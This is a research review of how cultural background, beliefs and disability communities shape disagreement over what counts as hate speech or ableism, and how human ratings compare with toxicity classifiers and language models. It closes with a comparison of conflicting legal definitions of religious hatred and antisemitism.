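| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.15 |
| India and Singapore | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
| China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |
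| Women | 0.110 | 0.108 | 1.02 |
| Men | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.98 |
| People aged 30 to 50 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.85 |

In six of the eight regions, people agreed with one another significantly more than with outsiders. The results for sub-Saharan Africa, North America and Western Europe remained significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons. Neither women nor men stood out from everyone else. The 41 people recorded as neither had a significant index of 2.17, but a figure from so few people is uncertain. The researchers take this result as a reason to recruit more non-binary annotators.

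North Americans had one of the highest levels of agreement among members, but at 0.143 it was only slightly better than chance. They agreed with one another a little more than with everyone else, but they hardly shared a view of these comments that a detector could learn.

Results for a broad group can also hide differences within it. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their index to a second dataset, in which 104 Americans rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The index was 0.91 for White raters as a whole, but 1.26 for White men and 0.75 for White women. White men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". However, only nine of the raters were White men, so a different nine might give a different result.

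### How much a country explains

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, analysed ratings from the same 4,309 people as the table, so the two sets of results are not independent evidence. On a scale that starts at 0, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in both Oceania and the East Asian group that includes China. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and adjusting for age, gender or social status did not remove the differences. However, the widest gap, 0.39 points, is small compared with the spread of ratings within each region, where the standard deviation was between 1.2 and 1.5.

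The researchers then estimated that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. The other 57% presumably comes from the comments themselves and from variation the statistical model doesn't explain.

These percentages probably understate the role of culture. This kind of model usually captures only how high a country's ratings are on average. Suppose people in one country object mainly to insults against religion and people in another mainly to insults against immigrants. Their average ratings could be identical, and the model would then attribute no variation to country, even though they would want different posts removed. The share attributed to individuals has a similar problem, because it includes differences caused by some people simply picking higher numbers.

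The D3CODE paper, by Davani and colleagues, provides some evidence of such selective disagreement. It reports that regional majorities diverged most on comments that mention a social group, even more than on comments chosen for being contested. One of these asked whether public support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America, and India and Singapore found it offensive, but majorities in the other four regions did not. However, with as few as three raters per region, one person could change the majority, so single examples are weak evidence.

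Half of the participants saw extremely offensive language defined as profanity or rude and hurtful words meant to insult a person or group. Regional differences were smaller among these participants but still significant. A written policy can evidently narrow such differences without removing them.

All participants also answered a questionnaire about their moral values. Two of its six scales, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), helped explain the regional differences. Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values matter far more than geography, but their figures support a weaker claim. People who scored one point above their country's average on the five-point Care scale gave ratings only 0.14 points higher, about a third of the gap between the strictest and most lenient regions. The estimated effect of a country's average Care score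 was larger, at 0.27, but 21 countries are too few to measure it precisely. The questionnaire explains little of the large variation between individuals.

### Who took part

The participants in CREHate and D3CODE were internet users who had signed up for paid surveys or labelling tasks, and D3CODE accepted only people who reported a high level of English. This leaves out most of the population in Egypt, Brazil or China, so neither dataset can show that, for example, Egyptians take offence more easily than Chinese people. The results are better evidence of the labels a company would get if it hired English-speaking online annotators in those countries, which is what Davani and colleagues set out to study.

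Some of the national samples are also small or lopsided. D3CODE includes only 57 people from Qatar and 43 from South Korea. Two thirds of its Chinese participants were between 30 and 50 years old, and they gave unusually low ratings, although the main results held when the researchers left them out. Its regions are rough groupings, and one pairs Singapore with India. Lee and colleagues treat nationality as culture and acknowledge that they did not compare ethnic groups within Singapore.

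Language may account for some of the apparent cultural differences. D3CODE's participants could answer "I do not understand this message". Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the East Asian group. People in Vietnam probably did not understand American internet comments better than Americans did. They may have been less willing to admit confusion in a paid task and guessed at some ratings instead. Testing this would require comments in people's own languages.

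### Beliefs and identities in the United States

Annotators' beliefs may explain more of the differences in their judgments than their country does. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swear words but attacked nobody. The participants then answered questions about their identity and attitudes.

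The table shows how these characteristics relate to ratings of the anti-Black posts. Each share of variation is the square of a reported correlation or, for gender and race, of a correlation calculated from the difference between groups. The shares overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Characteristic | Rated anti-Black posts as | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score for racist beliefs | Less offensive | 26% |
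| Stronger belief that hate speech does harm | More offensive | 20% |
| Stronger support for free offensive speech | Less offensive | 16% |
| Conservative rather than liberal | Less offensive | 14% |
| Woman rather than man | More offensive | 2–3% |
| Black rather than White | More offensive | 1% |

On average, Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and White participants rated them 3.59. Annotators' beliefs about racism predicted their ratings much better than their race did.

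The strongest association is partly circular, because the scale for racist beliefs measures whether people deny racial inequality or resent minorities, and one of the five posts asserts that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with that post will not find it offensive. The circularity hardly matters to a company that hires annotators, because the annotators' opinions will affect the labels either way.

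Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to ordinary annotation work, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. Those who scored higher on racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive, but political leaning was no longer significantly associated with the ratings. Across the two studies, conservative annotators and those who scored high on racist beliefs tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic. Such ratings are one way the unequal error against this dialect could get into a classifier. Both studies covered only the United States, and 85% of the participants in the larger one were White.

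### Predicting one person's label

A group's average rating is a poor guide to how any one member would rate a post. In Sap and colleagues' larger study, women rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means a randomly chosen woman would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen man about 59% of the time, so gender would predict an individual's opinion only slightly better than chance. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individuals' views from a group average the ecological fallacy.

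Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help a model predict individual annotators' labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans and trained a model with a separate output for each annotator. They then added components shared by all annotators of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random.

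Adding annotators' real demographic groups did not significantly improve the model's predictions. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the score for male annotators was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. But the model had already learned from each annotator's earlier labels, so the test shows only that demographics add little to those labels. Demographics might still help when nothing else is known about an annotator.

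Later work with language models also suggests that annotators' demographics add little to predictions of their ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that training language models on annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve these predictions, whereas training on their past ratings did. When Cai and Zafarani gave Llama 2, an old and weak model, the backgrounds of CREHate's annotators, its accuracy went from 57.2% to 56.8%. Examples of each person's earlier labels raised it to 61.5%. They also built a model designed to learn from combinations of attributes, such as being American, Christian and male. Removing the attribute information lowered its accuracy only from 77.4% to 76.2%.

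### Disagreement inside the targeted communities

Developers sometimes try to improve labels by hiring annotators from the group that a post targets. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) examined how much such annotators agree about reclaimed slurs. They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs (homophobic, sexist and anti-Black) and recruited 21 annotators from the targeted communities, with six to nine for each slur. The annotators judged each post twice, once assuming its author belonged to the group and once assuming the author was an outsider.

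The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for four of the questions.

| Question | Homophobic slur | Sexist slur | Anti-Black slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Is the slur reclaimed, and in what way? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Should a system report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should a system report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

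None of these figures is high. The lowest may be misleading, though, because alpha, like kappa, can fall to around zero when almost everyone gives the same answer to almost every post. So Black annotators may have largely agreed that a system should report outsiders who use the anti-Black slur.

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest why members of one community disagree. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the homophobic slur because it seemed to belong more to gay men who are not trans. Others had grown up outside the United States, in places where the same words or their equivalents carried different weight. Missing context also contributed to disagreement. One annotator took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

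Chance and colleagues treat the disagreement as a real difference of opinion rather than error, but their design cannot fully separate the two. They gave the annotators no training, some annotators found the types of reclamation hard to tell apart, and none labelled the posts a second time to show whether their answers were stable. The study also had no comparison group of outsiders, so it cannot show whether members agreed more with one another than with other people. The annotators came from professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so they were probably more alike in education and interests than members of their communities generally are.

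Even so, the results are a strong reason not to treat a community as having one view. Annotators from the targeted group know things that outsiders miss, but the majority view of six of them may differ from that of another six. When annotators disagree this much, a detector that gives a single verdict cannot agree with all of them.

Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective API's scores with the share of annotators who would report each post. For the anti-Black slur, the average gap between the two was 0.42 when the annotators assumed a Black author and 0.14 when they assumed an outsider. The comparison is rough, because Perspective's scores do not estimate that share, but it suggests that Perspective treats posts with this slur much as the annotators would if outsiders had written them.

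### Hate speech in Singapore's three languages

Communities differ in what they post as well as in how they judge posts. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (Ferrara, 2026) compares hateful comments in English, Chinese and Malay from Singapore-focused pages on Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. From 31 million items posted in 2025, Ferrara extracted 1.76 million comments that mention one of eleven groups. Language models then identified 3,323 of these as hateful.

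Ferrara used Cramér's V to measure how much the comments vary by language. It is 0 if the pattern is the same in every language and 1 if language determines it completely. The groups that people attacked varied most, at 0.25. Comments in English attacked a wide range of groups, most often Muslims, mainland Chinese and LGBTQ people. Comments in Chinese focused on mainland Chinese and Chinese Singaporeans, and comments in Malay on religious groups and LGBTQ people.

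The kind of threat a comment attributed to its target, such as economic or religious, varied less, at 0.15. Apart from emotion, moral language varied least, at 0.08. In all three languages, hateful comments appealed most often to purity and loyalty and much less often to fairness.

Part of this pattern could come from the method. Word lists are enough to find the name of a group, but a language model had to infer the threat and the moral appeal, using machine translations of the Chinese and Malay comments. Errors in translation or labelling can blur real differences between languages and lower V. When Ferrara checked labels made from translations against the originals, the kappa was only 0.56. Nearly all the Chinese and Malay comments came from Facebook, so some differences between languages may also be differences between platforms.

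Estimates of how much hate there was varied widely between models. Ferrara tested eight of them on 211 difficult comments that people had already labelled, and the best, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached a kappa of 0.42 with the human labels. Gemma 2 found 84% of the hateful comments, but fewer than half of the comments it flagged were hateful. Mistral Small found only a quarter of the hateful comments, though 70% of those it flagged were hateful. These figures imply that Gemma flagged more than five times as many comments as Mistral. Ferrara therefore does not give a single figure for the amount of hate speech and relies on comparisons between languages, which he repeated with a second model.

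Phi-4 did much better on a random sample of 89 comments, with an overall kappa of 0.91. Kappa was 1.00 for English, 0.89 for Chinese and 0.65 for Malay. The Malay results are the least certain because Malay had both the lowest kappa and the fewest hateful comments (403).

Ferrara suggests that a detector built around kinds of threat would transfer between languages better than one built around target groups, because the list of groups would need revising for each language. He did not build such a detector, so the suggestion is untested.

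## How do communities differ over what counts as disability bias?

Disabled people largely agree that open contempt for them is ableist, but they disagree about praise, pity and advice. *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) asked disabled people in India and the United States to score comments from 0 to 10 for ableism, meaning prejudice or discrimination against disabled people. "All people with disabilities are defective" averaged more than 9 in both countries. "It's amazing how positive you are!" averaged 5.28 among the Americans and 1.63 among the Indians.

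### Accounts of disability

People who disagree about whether a comment is biased against disabled people often also disagree about what disability is. In the medical account, disability is a defect of the body or mind, and the right response is to treat it. In the social account, people's surroundings disable them. On this view, stairs disable a wheelchair user, and a ramp removes the disability without changing her legs. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) bases its test of chatbot replies on the social account.

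The charitable account treats disability as a misfortune that calls for pity and help. Religious accounts may treat it as a trial, a punishment or something that God can heal. According to Phutane and Vashistha, many people in India see disability as a personal tragedy, a moral failure or the result of karma from a past life, and respond with charity or a search for a cure. Their Indian participants often rejected this view, and one compared disability to being left-handed, which nobody pities.

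Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, studied a comment that these accounts would judge differently: "I pray that God takes away your wheelchair forever!" A believer in healing may mean it as a blessing, and someone who holds the medical account may hear a clumsy wish for recovery. On the social account it is insulting, because the wheelchair lets its user get around. Google's Gemini labelled the comment "extremely malicious". A disabled participant judged it less harshly, suggesting that people who say this don't realise that somebody may need a wheelchair permanently.

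A definition of ableism can favor one side of this dispute. In *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 2,400 Reddit sentences about autism. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked disabled people to mark ableist phrases in short stories. Both teams used a definition that links ableism to the assumption that disabled people need "fixing", which is hard to reconcile with the medical account. Applied literally, the definition could count an autistic person's wish for treatment as prejudice. Rizvi and colleagues therefore told annotators not to flag medical language about oneself, such as "I need therapy".

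### "Disabled person" or "person with a disability"

"Person with a disability" and "person with autism" are person-first terms, while "disabled person" and "autistic person" are identity-first. Supporters of person-first wording want to avoid reducing anyone to a diagnosis. Supporters of identity-first wording reply that separating a person from a trait is only necessary if there is something wrong with the trait.

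Rizvi and colleagues cite research in which 87% of autistic American adults preferred identity-first wording. Smith and colleagues' participants criticised the phrase "a talented software engineer with autism" because it went against that preference. But preferring one term does not mean finding the other prejudiced, and preferences differ between disability communities. A detector that flagged "person with autism" would also flag posts by autistic people who describe themselves that way. Kim and colleagues told their annotators to judge harm by the norms of the community concerned rather than by wording alone.

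Kim and colleagues point out that "handicapped" is offensive in English but that the French government uses its equivalent. A detector that applied a translated English list of offensive terms to French text would therefore flag official wording.

Deaf identity raises a deeper disagreement. Many people who write "Deaf" with a capital D see themselves as members of a community with its own sign language and culture, and some reject the word "disabled" altogether. Suppose somebody writes to the parents of a deaf baby, "Don't worry, an implant will fix her." This is reassurance on the medical account, but a Deaf reader may take it to mean that her community is a problem to be eliminated. We can learn little from the rating studies about how common each reaction is. Phutane and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both put culturally Deaf people in the same category as others with hearing loss,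 and Kim and colleagues had no Deaf person on their team.

### American ratings of 200 comments

Phutane and colleagues collected 175 comments that disabled people had reported as ableist and 25 that were not. They recruited 130 disabled Americans and 60 non-disabled people, who each rated the toxicity and ableism of up to ten comments on a scale of 1 to 10. They also ran the comments through three toxicity classifiers (Perspective API, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI's moderation service) and four language models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1).

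Disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average toxicity score of 7.07. The paper's text gives the classifiers' average as 2.46, but its results table lists 3.34 for Perspective, 3.39 for Azure and 4.03 for OpenAI, which average 3.59. Differences in scale may explain part of the discrepancy, because the text gives Perspective's average as 2.60, and 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 10 corresponds to 3.34 on a scale from 1 to 10. By either set of figures, the classifiers rated the comments as far less toxic than the disabled raters did.

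Scores from Perspective and OpenAI's service do not measure severity as people's ratings do, so it is more informative to compare how classifiers and people rank the comments. The correlation with disabled people's ratings was 0.36 for Perspective, 0.56 for Azure and 0.57 for OpenAI, where 1 would mean an identical order. For the language models it ranged from 0.36 to 0.51, although the two sets of correlations may not cover the same comments. The language models came closer to disabled people's average score, but they weren't clearly better at ranking which comments were worse.

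Lowering Perspective's threshold would probably flag many harmless comments too, because its average score was only 1.44 points higher for ableist comments than for the others. Among disabled raters, the difference was 4.52 points.

The language models mostly underrated the toxicity of comments that weren't openly hostile. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, and GPT-4 gave it 3.80. "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" received 8.40 from disabled raters and 2.60 from Gemini. Non-disabled raters also rated the ableist comments less toxic than disabled raters did, averaging 6.01.

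When Phutane and colleagues asked about ableism instead of toxicity, the models diverged. For the ableist comments, disabled raters averaged 7.15 and non-disabled raters 6.19, while Gemini averaged 5.49 and Claude 8.23, a wider gap than the one between the two groups of people. Claude and Llama also overrated comments that were not ableist. For a comment explaining that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur, Claude gave an ableism score of 6.6 and Llama 6.0, while disabled raters gave 1.33. A platform that removed comments based on such scores would silence people who object to ableism.

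### The same comments in India

Phutane and Vashistha took 100 of these comments, 85 of them ableist, and translated each into formal and casual Hindi. They collected ratings from 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India, and tested four American models and four Indian ones. Both studies report 130 disabled American raters. If these are the same people, the American results are not independent evidence. The table gives the average scores for the English comments, on a scale from 0 to 10.

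| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people in India | 7.13 | 6.97 | 2.43 |
| Disabled people in the US | 6.55 | 6.47 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o (US) | 7.57 | 8.98 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (US) | 8.34 | 9.32 | 2.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | 7.19 | 8.32 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 (US) | 7.06 | 7.61 | 0.70 |
| Nanda (India) | 6.69 | 7.04 | 2.29 |
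| Gajendra (India) | 4.84 | 6.98 | 3.91 |
| Krutrim (India) | 5.96 | 6.37 | 0.13 |
| Airavata (India) | 3.69 | 4.01 | 1.18 |

Few people produced the Indian averages in this table. Phutane and Vashistha collected 1,200 ratings of the 200 Hindi comments, or 600 pairs of toxicity and ableism scores. Each participant rated at most 20 comments, so at least 30 of the 45 Indians must have rated the Hindi comments, leaving at most 15 for the English ones. The differences between the two countries are statistically significant, but the tests treat the comments as the sample, so they are good evidence that the difference holds across comments but weak evidence that another 15 Indians would answer the same way.

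The researchers also recruited raters differently for each language. They found raters for the English comments in both countries through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and raters for the Hindi comments through personal contacts, disability organisations and social media. People who belong to a disability organisation may have firmer views about ableism than people who fill in surveys, so differences between the English and Hindi ratings may partly reflect how the raters were recruited.

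### Higher scores with more tolerant explanations

Indian raters gave the ableist comments higher scores than Americans did, yet many of their explanations were more forgiving. They considered telling somebody in pain to lose weight "good health advice", while American raters found it "extremely rude". They also tended to read praise as sincere. One said they sometimes wanted credit for being positive, because life is harder in a world that other people designed for themselves.

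Average scores combine very different comments. Indian raters were more lenient than Americans about praise and advice, but harsher about some personal insults. "Are you sure your partner loves you?" averaged 8.13 for ableism in India and 0.67 in the United States. American raters considered it rude but pointed out that anyone might say it to anyone. Indian raters thought it could awaken a disabled person's fear of being a burden. They gave it almost the same score for toxicity as for ableism, while Americans scored the two differently.

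Indian raters may also have given higher scores in general. They scored the ableist comments 0.50 points higher than the Americans did, and the other comments 1.31 points higher. If they had simply been more sensitive to ableism, the gap should have been larger for the ableist comments. Phutane and Vashistha quote many tolerant explanations but do not count them, so it is unclear how typical they were.

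### Did American models overrate ableism?

Phutane and Vashistha conclude that American models overrated harm and Indian models underrated it. The average ableism scores are consistent with their claim about American models. All four rated the ableist comments higher than Indian raters did, by between 0.64 and 2.35 points. But for toxicity, Llama's average was 0.07 points below the Indian raters' and Claude's was 0.06 above. Only Gemini's was more than a point above the Indian raters'.

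The models evidently treated ableism as a broader category than toxicity, one that includes friendly remarks. Claude and GPT-4o labelled a comment about a "very motivating" charity event "inspiration porn", a term for using disabled people's lives to inspire everyone else. The American models gave it an average of 6.18 for ableism, close to the American raters' 5.78 and far from the Indian raters' 2.8. On such comments, the models seem to follow an American definition. But American norms can't explain the models' high averages, which were even further above the American raters' averages than above the Indian raters'.

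Averaging people's ratings may explain some of the rest. If seven of ten people give a comment 10 for ableism and three give it 0, the average is 7. A model that always gives the rating most people chose would give the comment 10 and appear to overrate it by three points. It would also appear to underrate comments that only a minority considers ableist. The American models fit this pattern, since they scored the non-ableist comments lower than Indian raters did.

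Indian models underrated toxicity, but Nanda and Gajendra almost exactly matched the Indian raters' average for ableism. Gajendra's match is misleading because the model also gave the non-ableist comments 3.91. Some Indian models' responses stated that autism or depression is not a disability, a claim Indian raters firmly rejected. Three of the four are adapted from Meta's Llama models, so their origin is weak evidence of whether they reflect Indian views. Telling the models to consider the Indian context did not help much. Only Nanda's ableism scores changed significantly, from an average of 7.04 to 6.71.

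### Comments in Hindi

Phutane and Vashistha also report that all the models were more lenient in Hindi, but their detailed results support this for only most of them. GPT-4o and Gemini gave significantly lower toxicity and ableism scores in both kinds of Hindi. Llama and Claude gave significantly lower toxicity scores in both, but significantly lower ableism scores only in formal Hindi. Nanda's scores did not change significantly.

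The largest drops may come partly from translation. American models gave "What is wrong with you?" an average of 8.32 for toxicity in English and 3.17 in Hindi. The Hindi version literally asks what the person's trouble is, which can sound more like concern. Two other Hindi speakers had checked that the translations carried the same weight as the originals, but the tone of a single sentence can still shift. Indian raters' scores did not differ significantly between the languages, but with so few raters, recruited differently for each language, the study could have missed a real difference.

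Hindi also marks how close two people are. The pronoun "tu" is intimate or rude, and "aap" is polite. Some Indian raters took "Why don't you get better glasses?" as a friend's question in casual Hindi and as an intrusion in formal Hindi, but a detector that receives only the text has no information about whether the writer is a friend. Overall, Indian raters scored casual comments as slightly less toxic than formal ones, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Claude, Llama and Krutrim rated casual comments as more toxic, while Gemini and Airavata rated them as less toxic.

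### Disagreement within disability communities

National averages don't show disagreement among people with the same disability. Smith and colleagues recruited 110 disabled Prolific users, all with some training in disability or diversity. Every participant at least somewhat agreed with the study's definition of ableism. Each then judged the sentences of a story about a character with a disability like their own. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators), ranged from 0.18 among people with reduced mobility to 0.40 among people with intellectual or learning disabilities.

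A second group of disabled people then assessed two sets of annotations for these stories. GPT-4o had written one, and the researchers had compiled the other from the first group's answers, with GPT-4o's help. Participants agreed with about 72% of the judgments in each set. Overall, 44% preferred GPT-4o's annotations and 23% the human ones, often because GPT-4o's were written more clearly. People seem to accept a judgment they are shown more readily than they would reach it themselves. A company that asks users whether they agree with its detector may therefore overestimate how far they share its definition of bias.

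Training does not remove the disagreement. Rizvi and colleagues taught their nine annotators about neurodiversity, the view that autistic and other minds are equally valid forms of human diversity, and gave them a glossary, but agreement was still low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25. In 48 of 100 highly disputed posts, the researchers found medical terms or stereotypes. Labels such as "high-functioning" are a typical problem. Many autistic people object to them, but an autistic person who uses one to ask for advice is unlikely to be attacking anyone.

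People may disagree most about pity. Kim and colleagues asked annotators with experience of disability to label 525 chatbot replies as harmful or safe, with two people judging each reply. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.31 overall and 0.09 for replies to prompts about pity and glorification. The lower figure is imprecise because it is based on only 33 replies, but it is consistent with the disagreement over praise in the other studies.

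### Tests published in 2026

The 2026 studies mostly tested older models, so they don't establish whether the newest ones do better. Smith and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Kim and colleagues tested Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Kim and colleagues also ran the replies through OpenAI's moderation service and a hate speech classifier, which flagged 1% and 2% of the harmful ones, respectively. Some of the harmful replies gave bad advice, such as telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to check an egg. Hate speech detectors are not designed to catch such advice, so the low figures mainly reflect a gap in the detectors' coverage.

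*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten small models, including two guard models, with two autistic annotators. On ambiguous sentences, the annotators often considered several readings and withheld a label, while most models called the sentence anti-autistic. Most models also flagged a question about whether the organisation Autism Speaks used to be good, because they mistook its misspelt name for a remark about how autistic people talk. The comparison covers only 15 sentences, too few to measure how common such mistakes are.

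Wang and Song's September 2026 test used newer models and included disabled people among its seven groups. But most of its hateful sentences were openly hostile, and people already agree about those.

### What a detector could do when disabled people disagree

A platform could remove only comments that disabled people in different places consistently reject, such as the one that calls them defective. Kim and colleagues propose a similar distinction between output that a model should never produce and output whose harm depends on preferences and community norms. Praise and advice would fall into the second category. A compromise between the American and Indian averages for "It's amazing how positive you are!" would be about 3.5, which represents neither group.

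Individual filters let users set their own limits on ableist speech instead of compromising on a shared rule. Heung, Azenkot and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is not Bliss*, showed possible designs to 23 disabled social media users. Participants preferred to choose which types of ableist speech to filter, and they favoured content warnings. They differed in how much ableism they were willing to see and doubted that AI would identify it accurately. With such a filter, a blind user could hide compliments about how well she copes while another user kept them. But a filter protects only the person who sets it, and disabled users have to do the work of choosing what to hide.

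Platforms that need a single label could give some annotators more weight, on the view that the targeted group knows best what harms it. The 2026 study of autistic communication uses labels that favour annotators who are autistic or hold accepting attitudes. The weights in each team average 1, so in a team of three, one person can outvote the other two only with a weight above 1.5. Modest differences in weight would therefore often leave the majority's label unchanged.

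Developers can also test a detector against each group separately. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) describes test sets built from the labels of autistic, non-autistic, accepting and prejudiced annotators. These sets contain only sentences on which all the chosen annotators agreed. Developers can use them to check which group's unanimous judgments a model matches, but the sets leave out sentences on which autistic people disagree.

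## Why do definitions of religious hatred conflict?

Definitions of religious hatred conflict because a religion is both a set of ideas, which people are free to reject, and a group of people, whom most policies protect. The people who write definitions disagree about when hostility to the ideas, or to a state or symbol linked with the group, becomes hostility to the group. They also disagree about what to assume when a post's context is unknown, as it usually is in automated detection.

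### Belief, sacred object and believer

Speech about religion can criticise a belief ("No god ever spoke to anyone"), insult something that believers hold sacred (a mocking cartoon of a prophet) or attack believers themselves ("Don't rent to Catholics"). Most hate speech policies protect believers and leave beliefs open to criticism. National laws differ most over insults to sacred things.

Suppose a man tears a page out of a scripture and posts a photo of it with the caption "These rules make no sense". The post threatens nobody and mentions no believers. Whether it is legal depends on where he lives:

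| Country | Likely result | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal | The constitution protects insults to religion |
| England | Legal | A crime would require threatening words or images and an intention to stir up religious hatred |
| Germany | Uncertain | Whether the insult could disturb public peace |
| India | Uncertain | Whether he deliberately and maliciously meant to outrage a group's religious feelings |
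| Denmark | Crime | Whether the scripture matters to a recognised religious community |
| Pakistan | Crime if it is the Quran | Defiling the Quran carries life imprisonment; for other scriptures, prosecutors must prove malice |

These laws differ in purpose as well as strictness. India's law protects the feelings of believers, while Denmark's protects the scriptures themselves. Denmark repealed its blasphemy law in 2017 but banned the improper treatment of scriptures in December 2023, after a series of Quran burnings.

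Religious traditions also disagree about whether a physical copy of scripture is sacred. Many Protestants regard only the message as holy and the paper as ordinary. Sikhs honour their scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, as a living teacher, so many of them see damage to a copy as something like an assault on a person. Some Muslim scholars recommend burning worn-out copies of the Quran as a respectful way to dispose of them, so a photo of a burning Quran page isn't always an insult.

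Wording can also blur the line between attacking a religion and attacking its members. "Islam is an infection and this town needs a cure" literally describes a religion, but the writer probably wants Muslims to leave. A detector that flags only attacks on people, and interprets the sentence literally, would allow it. But treating all harsh language about a religion as an attack on its members would silence reformers and former believers, who are often the religion's fiercest critics.

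### Three definitions of antisemitism

Antisemitism has several rival definitions, and the main disputes between them concern Israel rather than scripture. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA, 2016) defines antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". It adds eleven examples, seven of them about Israel, that could be antisemitic depending on the overall context.

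This definition has the strength of covering something older ones missed. In the early 2000s, people who attacked Jews in western Europe justified it by pointing to Israel, while researchers and monitoring groups were still looking mainly at the far right. The sociologist Peter Ullrich, who prefers a rival definition, concedes this strength in *Defending the JDA*. The definition's examples also give officials something concrete to apply. Ofir Dayan's *A General Framework for Defining Antisemitism*, an article for the Israeli research institute INSS, reports that 47 countries have adopted the definition. Kinzel and Poensgen (2024) argue in *Zur Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism (JDA)* that it also has legitimacy because Jewish organisations and elected governments helped to develop it over several years. Their employer, the German federation RIAS, uses the definition to record antisemitic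 incidents.

*The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (2021), written by scholars who found the IHRA definition unclear, defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews", or against Jewish institutions as Jewish. Five of its 15 guidelines describe antisemitism in general, five give examples about Israel that are antisemitic "on the face of it", and five give examples that are not.

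Its defenders argue that people oppose Israel or Zionism for many reasons, only some of which involve prejudice against Jews. Ullrich mentions Orthodox Jews who believe that only God can restore Israel, and anarchists and communists who hope for liberation from nation states in general. The historian Derek Penslar, who has testified as an expert in Canadian hate speech prosecutions, writes in *Who's Afraid of Defining Antisemitism?* (2022) that he found the IHRA definition difficult to use in court. It did not help him separate conspiracy fantasies about Israel from statements that were hostile but accurate or plausible.

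Kinzel and Poensgen reply that the Declaration has gaps and contradictions of its own. They find it unclear how much context should count, and how to classify comparisons between Israel and Nazi Germany. They also object that its drafters worked without the major Jewish organisations, which may explain why hardly any institution has adopted it.

Nexus Project's *The Nexus Document*, written by an American task force in 2021 and updated in 2024, tries to keep the idea of a double standard but judge it by the reason for the different treatment. Under this definition, treating Israel differently solely because it is a Jewish state is antisemitic, but paying it more attention than other countries is not proof of antisemitism. An American might do so because Israel receives American aid, for instance. In Jewish Journal's *Nuance is crucial in fighting hate*, one of the document's drafters rejects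 the charge that it excuses almost any anti-Zionism short of violence, and points to its seven examples of antisemitic behaviour towards Israel or Zionism. A harder objection, from INSS, is that people who say they oppose all ethnic nationalism seldom call for dismantling any state except Israel, so their stated reason may not be the real one.

### Where the definitions would label a post differently

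The table applies the three texts to hypothetical posts.

| Post | IHRA | Jerusalem Declaration | Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jews control the banks" | Antisemitic | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| "Jews in this town must answer for Gaza" | Antisemitic | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| "Israel's existence is a racist endeavour" | Close to a listed example | Not in itself | Not in itself |
| "There should be one state with equal rights for Jews and Palestinians" | Unclear | No | Not in itself |
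| "I boycott Israel and no other country" | Possibly, as a double standard | Not in itself | Only if the reason is that Israel is Jewish |
| "Israel is acting like the Nazis" | Listed example | Not addressed by name | Not addressed by name |

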